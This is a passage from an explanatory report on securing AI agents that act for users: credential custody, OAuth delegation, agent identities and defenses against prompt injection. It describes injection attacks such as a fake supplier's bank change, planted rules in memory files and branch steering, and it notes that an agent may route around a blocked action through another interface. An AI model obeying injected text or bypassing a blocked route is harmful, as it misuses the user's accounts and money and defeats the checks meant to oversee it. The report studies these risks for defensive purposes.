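1. **Propose.** The agent makes its normal request, with a reference in place of the secret. Software outside the agent turns this into an exact description, *o*, which covers the action, the credential, the important details, an expiry time and the number of uses. The custodian adds a random value, *r*, which it will accept only once.
2. **Authorize.** The user's device displays *o*. If the user approves, the device computes β = H(D ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), and the passkey signs β. H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. D is a fixed label, and ‖ joins the values end to end. The same confirmation releases the value that unlocks the secrets.
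3. **Redeem.** The custodian marks *r* as used and checks the expiry time. It then computes β again from the description it received and checks the signature.
4. **Use.** The custodian decrypts the secret, carries out the operation at the service and returns only the result to the agent.

Suppose the user approves a $38.50 payment to a supplier and an attacker changes the amount to $385. This changes the description's fingerprint and therefore β, so the signature no longer matches. Sending the original approval a second time also fails, because the custodian has already used *r*.

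Users would soon give up if they had to sign every request to read an inbox, so SUDP also allows standing grants, which cover repeated use until they expire. These grants bring back some of the risk, because a deceived agent can repeat any action within a grant's scope.

### What the protocol assumes, and how its designers tested it

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP ties each use of a secret to the user's authorization and keeps the secret from the agent. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, a private channel between the user's device and the custodian, and the custodian following the protocol. The custodian briefly holds the decrypted secrets in memory, where malicious code could copy them. Protecting them there requires special hardware, such as the processors used for confidential virtual machines.

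The proof also holds only if the description of the operation includes every detail that affects what the service will do, the user's device displays the description faithfully, and nobody can add to it after the approval. A direct payment request can meet these conditions because it includes the amount and the recipient. A click on a "Place order" button is much harder to describe, because the basket and the price are stored at the shop and can change before the click. Even with a perfect description, SUDP will carry out a bad operation if the user approves it.

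Website logins are also difficult. If the custodian logs in and gives the agent the session cookie, the agent has reusable authority by the protocol's definition. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a service's reply may carry authority, but they let whoever deploys SUDP decide what the agent may receive. The custodian could keep the cookie and add it to each request, but the user would then have to approve each request or sign a standing grant for the site.

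Yu and colleagues wrote a working version and timed it over 100 runs. A request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct request with a key. The added delay is negligible, but the test ran on one machine with a simulated passkey, so it left out network delays and the time a person needs to read and approve a request. They have not yet measured the overhead of approvals in realistic use or produced a computer-checked version of their proofs.

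### What services would have to change

A company could use SUDP with some services now, because the custodian presents the same key or token that the service already accepts. For wide use, more services would need to accept orders, cancellations and similar actions as direct requests that include all the important details. Many shops offer these actions only through web pages designed for people.

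Services would also have to let customers replace and revoke their keys. SUDP can keep a key away from the agent, but a thief who already has a copy can go straight to the service and use it. According to Yu and colleagues, the damage from a stolen key is limited to the period before it is replaced only if keys are regularly replaced and revoked.

Users need passkeys that support PRF, a feature that produces the value used to unlock the secrets. Passkeys are widely available, but PRF support may be missing. A user who loses every registered passkey also loses the stored secrets, so users need to register a spare.

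Websites could reduce the risk from sessions without adopting SUDP. A shop could give an agent a session that expires after one errand and require the customer's passkey again before a payment or a change of address. European payment rules already include a similar idea called dynamic linking, which ties the customer's confirmation to a specific amount and payee. Yu and colleagues count it among the closest existing practices to SUDP, but note that it assumes the customer is using a trusted app directly. If an agent is operating the shop's website, the shop needs to send the confirmation request to the customer's own device, where the agent cannot answer it.

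## Giving each agent its own identity and limited permissions

A shop that wants extra confirmation when an agent places an order has to know that the buyer is an agent. If the agent uses the customer's own login, the shop usually can't tell. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) classes this use of a login as impersonation and warns that it creates gaps in accountability.

Giving an agent its own identity lets a service log the agent's actions, limit its rights and cut it off without affecting the user. It also keeps a user's agents separate from one another. If several agents share the user's password, the user has to change it to stop one of them, then give the new password to the others.

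An agent that has proved who it is can still do harm if its permissions are too broad, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. So the service also has to control what the agent may do, and many services use OAuth for this.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. For example, an office manager could use it to let an AI assistant email suppliers from her Gmail account.

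1. The assistant's app sends her to a Google page with a request that identifies the app and lists the scopes it wants. Here it wants only one, `gmail.send`.
2. She signs in to Google, so the app never receives her password. Google shows her what access the app wants, and she consents or refuses.
3. If she consents, Google sends the app a short-lived code. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every request it makes to Gmail.
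4. Gmail checks the token each time. It will send a message for the app, but it refuses a request to read the inbox because the token's scope does not include reading.
5. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The app may also have a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking her again, so the access can last for months.
6. When she no longer wants the assistant to send email, she revokes the grant in her Google account. Her password and her other apps keep working.

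Revocation may not take effect at once. Some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, so a token the app already has may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes reduce this delay and the time a thief has to use a copied token.

### Naming both the user and the agent

Google can identify the manager and the app from this token, but it can't tell which agent is acting if the app runs several. *RFC 8693* defines an OAuth extension called token exchange, which covers both delegation and impersonation. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how an agent uses it. The agent sends its own credential and the user's original token to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The server returns a new token that names the user in a field called `sub`, for subject, and the agent in a field called `act`, for actor. A service that receives it can check the rights of both and record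 that the agent acted for the user.

If the assistant passes part of its task to a second agent, a token can list both agents in nested `act` fields. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking this list from one exchange to the next. They propose six formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see. McGuinness (2026) describes a similar inconsistency between token types in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extra fields for the purpose of a delegation and for constraints such as time limits.

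These are all proposals, so a company can't yet count on another company's services to support them. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace the authorization back to the person who started the chain.

### Agent identities in the workplace

An employer controls both its agents and many of the services they use, so it can give agents separate identities without waiting for the rest of the web. Microsoft's system for this, Entra Agent ID, is part of the Microsoft service that organizations use to manage employees' sign-ins. It had been generally released by May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*.

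Each agent has a unique ID and can have a sponsor, an accountable person or group whom security staff can contact after an incident. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for all the agents made from it, so the agents have no passwords, passkeys or other credentials of their own. In Microsoft's example, a company has a blueprint called "Sales Assistant Agent", and its sales teams for North America, South America and other markets each use a separate agent made from it. An administrator can stop all these agents from signing in by disabling the blueprint.

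An Entra agent can act for a person or on its own. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains that a blueprint can't start a sign-in itself, so an agent acting for a person needs that person's token from an app where they have signed in. The blueprint then exchanges this token for one with the person as subject and the agent as actor. When an agent works on its own, the agent is the subject of the token, and Microsoft requires an administrator to consent to its permissions.

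The blueprint makes many agents easier to manage but weakens the separation between them. An administrator can grant a permission to the blueprint and let all its agents inherit it, so the South American agent may receive access that only the North American one needs. The agents also depend on the same credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that an attacker who obtains a blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent identity under it.

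### What a scope leaves out

Google describes the `gmail.send` scope as "Send email on your behalf," and it does not restrict who receives the email or why the agent sends it. The office manager wanted her assistant to write to suppliers, but the same token would let it send her company's price list to a competitor. Google's broadest Gmail scope also lets an app read all her email and permanently delete it.

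File access has the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of the scope `files.read`, which can't specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant, how many times the scope can be used, or that access ends when the task is complete. An agent might finish in two minutes and still have access for the rest of the hour.

Broad permission scopes mattered less when developers decided in advance what an app would do. A newsletter program may have permission to send any email, but it sends only newsletters. An agent decides what to send while it is running, and text from a malicious web page can influence that decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) finds that scopes remain coarse in two newer standards, the Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools) and Agent-to-Agent (which connects agents to one another).

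A company can add the missing limits in a gateway, which could let the assistant email only addresses on the supplier list. Someone then has to maintain the list, and the assistant can't email a new supplier until that person adds the address.

### Handing part of a task to a second agent

Suppose the manager asks her assistant to compare a supplier's latest invoice with the original order and to email the supplier about any difference. The assistant gives the comparison to a second agent that specializes in documents. If the assistant passes on its own token, the document agent can send email too, although it only needs to read two files.

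Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that reduces permissions automatically at each step. It represents the people and agents as a principal chain, C = ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩, in which p₀ is the person and each agent receives its authority from the one before it. Each has a scope, S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions that it may not carry out in one session. When two scopes meet, the result is:

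S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what is in both sets, and ∪ keeps everything in either. Permissions can therefore only shrink, while prohibitions can only accumulate. A new agent gets the intersection of the previous agent's scope and the scope of its own role. In the office example, the resources and actions might look like this:

| | Resources | Actions |
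|---|---|---|
| Manager | Invoices, orders, contracts, mailbox | Read, edit, send, pay |
| Assistant | Invoices, orders, mailbox | Read, send |
| Document agent's usual role | Invoices, orders, contracts | Read, edit |
| Document agent in this task | Invoices, orders | Read |

The document agent can normally open contracts and edit files, because other employees need it to. It can't do either when working for the assistant, because the assistant has neither right to pass on. It can't send email either, because that isn't part of its role. Software outside both agents limits the document agent to the permissions both have, so a malicious instruction can't make the assistant pass on more.

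*Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out a model in which every authorized agent must have a chain of delegation that begins with a user who is allowed to access the resource. So if the company removes the manager's access to the order files, the document agent can no longer read them for her.

Revoking access is harder when two people use the same agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA, in which an administrator can revoke one link in the chain and the agent keeps its access as long as another independent path remains valid. The document agent could then keep working for the bookkeeper after the manager's grant ends. But the service must also check whose request the agent is handling, or the manager could still reach the files through the bookkeeper's grant.

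### Limits that add up across agents

Narrow permissions may still allow a harmful series of actions. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send external email can leak the files by emailing them. In X, Muruaga addresses this by prohibiting certain combinations of actions. A gateway records the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination, even if different agents took the earlier steps.

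This rule would also block the office task, because the assistant has to email a supplier after the document agent has read an invoice. Muruaga's system lets the user declare the session's purpose in advance, and this declaration can lift the ban on a specific pair. The rule then no longer protects against that pair during the session, so the company needs another check, such as the supplier list.

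Each session also has a delegation budget with six ceilings:

B = (δ_max, β_max, ρ_max, σ_max, κ, cost_max)

The ceilings cover the number of times agents can delegate further, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains, and the computing cost. Agents can't change them. In one test, Muruaga set the limit on irreversible effects at two, and the gateway blocked the third money transfer.

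Potential damage, or "blast radius", needs careful accounting. The company gives each resource r a score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if the score fits within the unspent part of the budget:

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

For example, if the ceiling is 0.8 and the assistant has used 0.3, it can't reach a resource with a score of 0.6 because only 0.5 remains. The document agent inherits the amount already used, so it can't reach the resource either. If it started with a fresh budget of 0.8, it could, and the assistant could evade the limit by delegating. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows from one agent to the next, but it may stay the same size unless the company also sets the budget to shrink with each delegation.

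Before each action, the gateway checks the agent's identity, scope and budget, and whether the request belongs to the current session. It also checks that any high-impact action has a valid approval, that it can write to the audit log, and that the action fits the declared purpose. If any check fails, the gateway blocks the action.

Muruaga tested the design on public prompt-injection benchmarks. On InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the attacks meant to do direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only one action that was within the agent's scope. The list of prohibited combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair from it, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded.

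For a harder test, Muruaga used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace, and inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, as if the attack had completely fooled the model. The gateway reduced the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from 75% to 100%, depending on the setting, to zero in every setting. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the remaining attacks used the same type of action as the user's request, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two.

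The protection also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when the test simulated a person approving risky actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the gateway refused those actions outright. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with simulated approvals.

These results come from one independent researcher, who also designed some of the attacks, and all the benchmarks are synthetic. The system does not check whether the amount of a permitted payment is right. It also does not carry over its record of earlier actions when a session ends, and in Muruaga's tests an attacker got past it by reading data in one session and sending that data in another. This matters for agents like Grok Bot that keep their files between tasks, because a malicious instruction could make the agent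 save a document one day and send it the next.

### How an agent identifies itself to a website

An online shop won't have issued an OAuth token to an agent it has never dealt with. Websites have traditionally recognized automated visitors by their network address and the User-Agent header, a line of text in each request that identifies the browser or program. But anyone can copy the header, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers.

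Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft of the standard. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds the web address, the time of signing and an expiry time. The shop downloads the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. It can then allow, limit or block requests from the holder of that address.

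A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. It does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. At a minimum, the signature covers the website's domain and the address of the key, but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who intercepts such a request could reuse the signature anywhere on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can also sign more of the request, which makes sense for an order form.

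The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the web address, but each shop may keep accepting it until the shop next updates its copy.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, added commercial information to this system (Help Net Security, *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, 2025). An agent can signal that it wants to look up or buy a product, help the shop recognize an existing customer, and supply payment data. Agents must register, and Visa publishes their public keys in its directory, so the shop can rely on Visa's approval as well as the operator's web address.

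*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how Cloudflare can check these requests for a shop. Each signature includes a nonce, which is a random value used only once, and a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare checks that the signature is valid and has not expired, and rejects any nonce it has seen recently so that nobody can reuse a copied request. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same foundation.

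Shops and payment companies are still testing how to recognize agents. In November 2026, more than 140 participants joined a Visa programme for such testing, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. One of them, the payment company Worldline, had completed live purchases by agents in several European countries that summer.

### Which software, for whom, and with what permission

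A company may call an agent "verified" after checking only one of three things: which software is making the request, whom it acts for, or what it is allowed to do. The methods in this section and the last provide different evidence about each.

| What the service receives | Which software? | For whom? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's session cookie | Unknown | Apparently the account holder | Anything the session allows |
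| OAuth token with `sub` and `act` | The agent in `act` | The user in `sub` | Actions within the token's scope |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Software with a key from a known address | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trusted Agent Protocol signature | An agent registered with Visa | A customer, if the agent includes the data | Browsing or paying, without the user's detailed limits |

If a malicious page tricked a legitimate agent into buying something, the shop would see a valid signature from a registered agent, even though the user never asked for the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore distinguishes Visa's protocol, which authenticates the agent to the shop, from signed mandates, which record what the user authorized.

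### Privacy, and accounts made for people

A stable identity helps a shop recognize an agent, but it also makes the agent's user easier to track. If every user's agent had its own key, shops could compare their records and link one person's purchases, even if the person used a different email address at each shop. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person exposes personal information. Changing the key regularly is not enough to prevent tracking, because Web Bot Auth identifies the agent by its web address, which stays the same.

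If an operator signs every user's requests with one company key, a shop learns only which product they came from. But the shop can't use the signature to block one abusive user without also blocking the product's other users. The operator could instead use the company key for browsing and identify a user only to shops where that person has an account, since those shops already know who the user is.

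An agent that can prove its identity may still be unable to get an account, because many registration forms ask for a phone number, a date of birth or a CAPTCHA, and some workplace systems accept only ordinary user accounts. For such workplace systems, Microsoft lets an organization give an agent a second account like an employee's, which Entra marks as belonging to an AI agent. This makes attribution harder again, because Microsoft records requests from these accounts as user requests, and an investigator has to compare them with the sign-in logs to find out that an agent made them.

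An Entra identity also works only within the organization that created it. If the assistant needs to order from an outside supplier's website, the office manager has to lend it her own account or, if the supplier's rules allow, open one for it.

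## When a page or message gives the agent instructions

An assistant that orders from a supplier through the office manager's account can buy anything she can buy there. Suppose it also reads her email and pays her invoices, and a stranger posing as the supplier emails her that the company has changed banks and payments should go to a new account. If the assistant follows these instructions, the stranger can get paid even though the rest of the system works correctly. The isolated machine still keeps the agent away from other users, the credential store enters the right password on the right website, and the bank receives a normal request from a signed-in customer. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without authority has got it to use authority that it legitimately holds.

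Prompt injection can make an agent that is signed in and able to pay place an order or leak a document, whereas a chatbot with no accounts usually just gives a bad answer, which the user can ignore. Anthropic says browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain hostile text and because the agents can do so many things in response. All four agents Pirch and colleagues examined mix trusted and untrusted text in one input, so the model has to tell the user's words from a stranger's by judgement alone.

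### What a theft requires, and what prevention costs

An attacker can steal through an agent only if the agent reads text the attacker can influence, has access to something private or valuable, and can act on that access or send data out. If an agent that reads the attacker's text is logged in to a bank and can make payments, the attacker could take money without learning any secrets. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but each also helps make the agent useful.

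Without reading untrusted text, the agent could still reorder a known product, but it couldn't compare customer reviews or process a supplier's invoice. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 400 tasks across four test websites. It consulted untrusted content in about a fifth of its steps, with an average of 11 queries per task. The researchers chose websites where ordinary work involves such content, so other jobs may need it less.

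Without private access, the agent could look up cartridges but couldn't see which one the user bought last time or order it from the user's account. OpenAI's cloud browser had this limit until it accepted logins.

An agent that can't act or send anything could recommend a cartridge, but the user would have to buy it. Stopping an agent from sending data is also hard, because a web address can contain text copied from a private document, and opening the address delivers that text to the site's owner. A "read-only" browser therefore needs network restrictions too. A provider can instead let the agent act but ask the user to confirm each important action, which takes time and attention.

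Another option is to divide the work between two agents. One has no accounts, and it reads the reviews and chooses a cartridge. The other is signed in and buys the cartridge without opening a review. This works only if the first agent passes on very little, such as a product number and a price, which leave almost no room for an instruction. A paragraph of free text could carry the attacker's words to the buying agent.

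### How often attacks succeed

Newer models resist these attacks far better than 2025 models did. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a browser test in which the attacker tries several injections and keeps the best. Attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

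Results from other tests vary widely. Those in the table come from Anthropic, VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card (the safety report published with a model), and a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0% with the model alone, 1.4% with added safeguards | Anthropic |
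| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

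A single test result is a poor guide to how well a model resists injected instructions, as Opus 4.6 shows. It resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it used a graphical interface, attackers who had enough attempts succeeded most of the time. Injected content never succeeded against it in the browser tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing attacks on agents. Someone choosing a shopping agent would therefore learn more from a test in which the agent clicks through websites, and from checking how many attempts the attacker had.

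No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also invent new methods, which an older test may not include. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack succeeded against three recent models even without the company's classifiers, but Anthropic first developed that test for the product's pilot.

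There is less evidence about other companies' models. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic tested injection in four settings. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.x. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* also cites a benchmark of six web agents in which attacks succeeded 25% of the time on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Malicious buttons worked up to 3.5 times as well as malicious links.

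Malicious instructions can also persist in files that an agent keeps between tasks. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks that placed them in the files where agents store standing instructions and preferences. In a test across several sessions, with ten trials, the attacks' average success rate was 93.3% against Claude Opus 4.7, 40.0% against GPT-5.5 and 23.3% against GPT-5.2. Opus 4.7 may have done worst because text in its own instruction file looks like something the user wrote. In one case it recognized a planted rule about favouring a brand and refused to follow it, but it left the rule for the user to delete, and the rule was still there in later sessions.

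### Why a low rate adds up

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*. One attack then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

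The formula overestimates the risk here because the attempts are not independent. Some situations are easy to exploit and others resist almost every variation, so an attempt that follows a failure is less likely to succeed than the average attempt. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. Either way, an attack that fails 19 times out of 20 can still become likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying.

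An agent that runs all day gives attackers many chances, because each email and web page it opens may contain another attempt. An attacker can also send the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few of their agents to follow it. Providers can reduce the number of attempts by stopping a task once they detect an injection and by blocking the source for all their users.

### Training the model and screening its work

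Developers can train a model on examples in which a page or file contains instructions, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This protects the agent everywhere without an extra check at each step, and it probably explains much of the improvement in the browser tests. But the training only makes mistakes rarer. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

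Many agents start with a file that contains a warning to ignore suspicious instructions, but written warnings are a weaker defense. Pirch and colleagues point out that nothing outside the model enforces them, so text the model reads later can override them.

A provider can add classifiers, which are separate models or programs that flag suspicious material. An input classifier checks pages and messages for hidden instructions, while an action classifier checks what the agent is about to do, as Auto Review does for Grok Bot. In Anthropic's tests, safeguards outside the model stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the browser. They stopped only about a quarter of those that succeeded against Opus 4.6 in computer use after 200 attempts.

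Classifiers also have to allow legitimate actions. A classifier that blocks every change of bank details would stop the fake supplier, but it would also block a real supplier that has changed accounts. An action classifier may detect only a payment of a plausible amount to a known company, with nothing to show that a stranger supplied the account number.

### Writing the whole plan first

Another approach keeps hostile text away from the model that makes decisions, on the assumption that such text will fool any model that reads it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to agents that use a screen. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before seeing any page. A second model looks at the screen, but only to answer questions in the program, such as whether a login form is visible or where a button is.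 Ordinary software runs the program and uses the answers to choose among branches the planner has already written.

For the printer cartridge, the program might open the shop's website, close any cookie banner, find the last order and add the same cartridge to the cart. If the total is $40 or less, it continues to the checkout. Otherwise, it stops. An instruction in a product review to email the user's order history has no effect, because the program has no step for sending email.

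The planner has to account in advance for everything that might appear on the screen. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged 213 lines, with about 41 function calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. Programs for an earlier benchmark, in which agents called well-defined tools instead of using a screen, averaged 52 lines and four branches.

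This rigidity makes the agent much less useful. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but they count a task as successful if any of five attempts works. On a single attempt, the protected system completed 28.4% of 109 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection. Retrying may be fine for changing a font, but five attempts at a purchase could produce several orders. The system also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text providers use to measure and charge for a model's work) as the unprotected agent.

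An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, the screen-reading model reports it as a real one, and the program clicks it because its plan includes closing such banners. The click takes the agent to the attacker's site.

The team tried two checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught simple advertisements but missed more elaborate ones. Asking another model to confirm each answer failed to separate fake banners from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks, and raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent. The fixed plan still limits the damage, because an attacker can misuse only the actions already in it, but plans that include a payment remain attractive targets.

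### Planning one action at a time

An agent can also take the right action in its program but click the wrong place on the page. Choudhary and colleagues tested this in Foerster's system with a task that required upvoting a post on a test forum. They added misleading content to the page, and in four of five runs the agent clicked the downvote button of another post. The program and the branch it took were unchanged, so protecting the plan was not enough to prevent the wrong click.

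Their own system, Secure-CUA, protects both. It also writes a new short program for each action, so it can adapt to what is on the screen. Suppose a shopkeeper asks it to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, and the review says to paste it into the title field instead. Secure-CUA takes four steps:

1. **Hide.** Software covers the review and all other untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders.
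2. **Commit.** A model that sees only the covered screen writes a program for the next action. The program fixes what to ask about the hidden content, what type of answer to accept and how to use it.
3. **Ask.** A separate model reads the review and answers. The program can use a number or a yes-or-no answer to make a choice. Free text arrives as a sealed reference that the program can place in a field but cannot read.
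4. **Act.** Another model finds the description field on the covered screen. Only then does the software insert the review and carry out the action.

Choudhary and colleagues express the rule for choosing an action as:

action = f_act(*T*, f_end(*U*))

*T* is the trusted part of the screen and *U* is the untrusted part. The function f_end determines which values the program may take from *U*, and f_act determines how those values may affect the action. The system fixes both functions before anything reads *U*. In the example, the review supplies the text that the agent types, but cannot change where the text goes.

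The team ran 400 tasks on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, five times with each of three models. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for Foerster's system. Results varied widely by model and site. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did 20.4 percentage points better than the unprotected agent on the shop-administration site, but with Opus 5 it did as much as 13.4 points worse in one setting. Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long, around seven minutes per task.

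These runs contained no attacks. The security claim rests on a proof, which assumes the software correctly labels everything an attacker controls. For the test, the team wrote the labelling rules by hand, which would be difficult for a shopping agent that may visit any shop. The proof also assumes the website's owner is honest, so it covers a malicious review on a genuine shop but not a fake shop where an attacker controls the prices, buttons and checkout.

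Hidden content can still mislead the agent within the permitted limits. If a seller falsely writes that a cartridge fits the user's printer, the separate model may answer "yes" and the agent may buy it. Secure-CUA controls how the program uses an answer but does not check whether the answer is true.

### Checking the effect, whatever route the agent takes

A check just before an action takes effect can limit the harm after the model has made a mistake, but it has to cover every way of performing that action. Suppose a company blocks its agent from sharing files with outsiders through the browser. If the agent also has a terminal or a direct connection to the file service, it can bypass the rule by sending the same request there. This could happen without an attack, because an agent that finds a button blocked may look for another way to finish its task. Many agents, including Grok Bot, have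 such alternatives.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes rules based on an action's effect, such as sharing a file or recording a payment, rather than a particular button or command. A company first lists every way an agent can cause each effect, including through the screen, the command line, application programming interfaces (APIs, which let programs contact a service directly), scripts and the Model Context Protocol. Software then translates requests from all these routes into a common description, which includes who is acting, the operation, the recipient and the quantity, and applies the same policy to them.

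If the policy allows the request, the software issues a single-use ticket for that route. An agent that switches from the screen to the command line needs a new ticket, because the two may behave differently. For example, a sharing dialog might give read access by default while the equivalent command gives edit access. Just before the action takes effect, software next to the service rechecks the request, the permission and the current state. If someone has changed the file or withdrawn the permission since the ticket was issued, the request fails.

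The protocol also links all tickets for one request, so the service carries out that request only once. If the confirmation goes missing, the system records the outcome as unknown and the agent has to find out what happened before trying again. For a purchase, this would prevent a lost confirmation from leading to a second order.

Zhu and Wang tested which parts of the protocol matter in 1,732 scenarios covering 12 kinds of effect and 60 routes. A guard on only one interface made the right decision in 33.3% of scenarios, and a policy shared by all interfaces did so in 83.1%. The shared policy was wrong in the other 292: in 96 the agent switched routes after getting approval, in 96 something changed before the action, and in 100 separate steps added up to a leak. For example, an agent could read a confidential file through one interface and send its contents through another. The full protocol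 got all 1,732 right.

That perfect score shows that the protocol follows its own rules, not that it would stop every attack on a real agent. Zhu and Wang generated the scenarios themselves and have kept the code and data private. They measured whether decisions were correct, but not how much delay or computation the checks add. The result also depends on a complete list of routes. The protocol cannot interpret arbitrary shell commands, so a company would have to replace an open terminal with a limited set of defined operations, which would make the agent less flexible.

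A company can put the final check next to its own file store or payment system, but an agent's provider can't install one in somebody else's shop. On its own side, the provider can remove routes the agent doesn't need and apply the same policy to the browser, the terminal and connected apps. Even a complete set of checks only enforces the permissions a person has given. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their protocol can't show whether that person understood the request, so the fake supplier's new bank account would pass if the office manager had approved it without noticing the change.

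## When a person must approve, and what the approval covers

An office manager can catch a change to a payee's bank account only if the agent asks for her approval before paying and shows her the account it will pay. Both the timing of the request and what her approval covers therefore matter.

### How a system decides when to ask

The simplest method is a fixed list of sensitive actions that need approval. According to Meta, for example, Muse shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval before it sends an email or buys something. People can remember a short list, and software can enforce it without relying on a model's judgement. But if one entry covers all purchases, a $4 cable needs the same approval as a $4,000 laptop, and the agent can take a harmful action without asking if nobody thought to list it.

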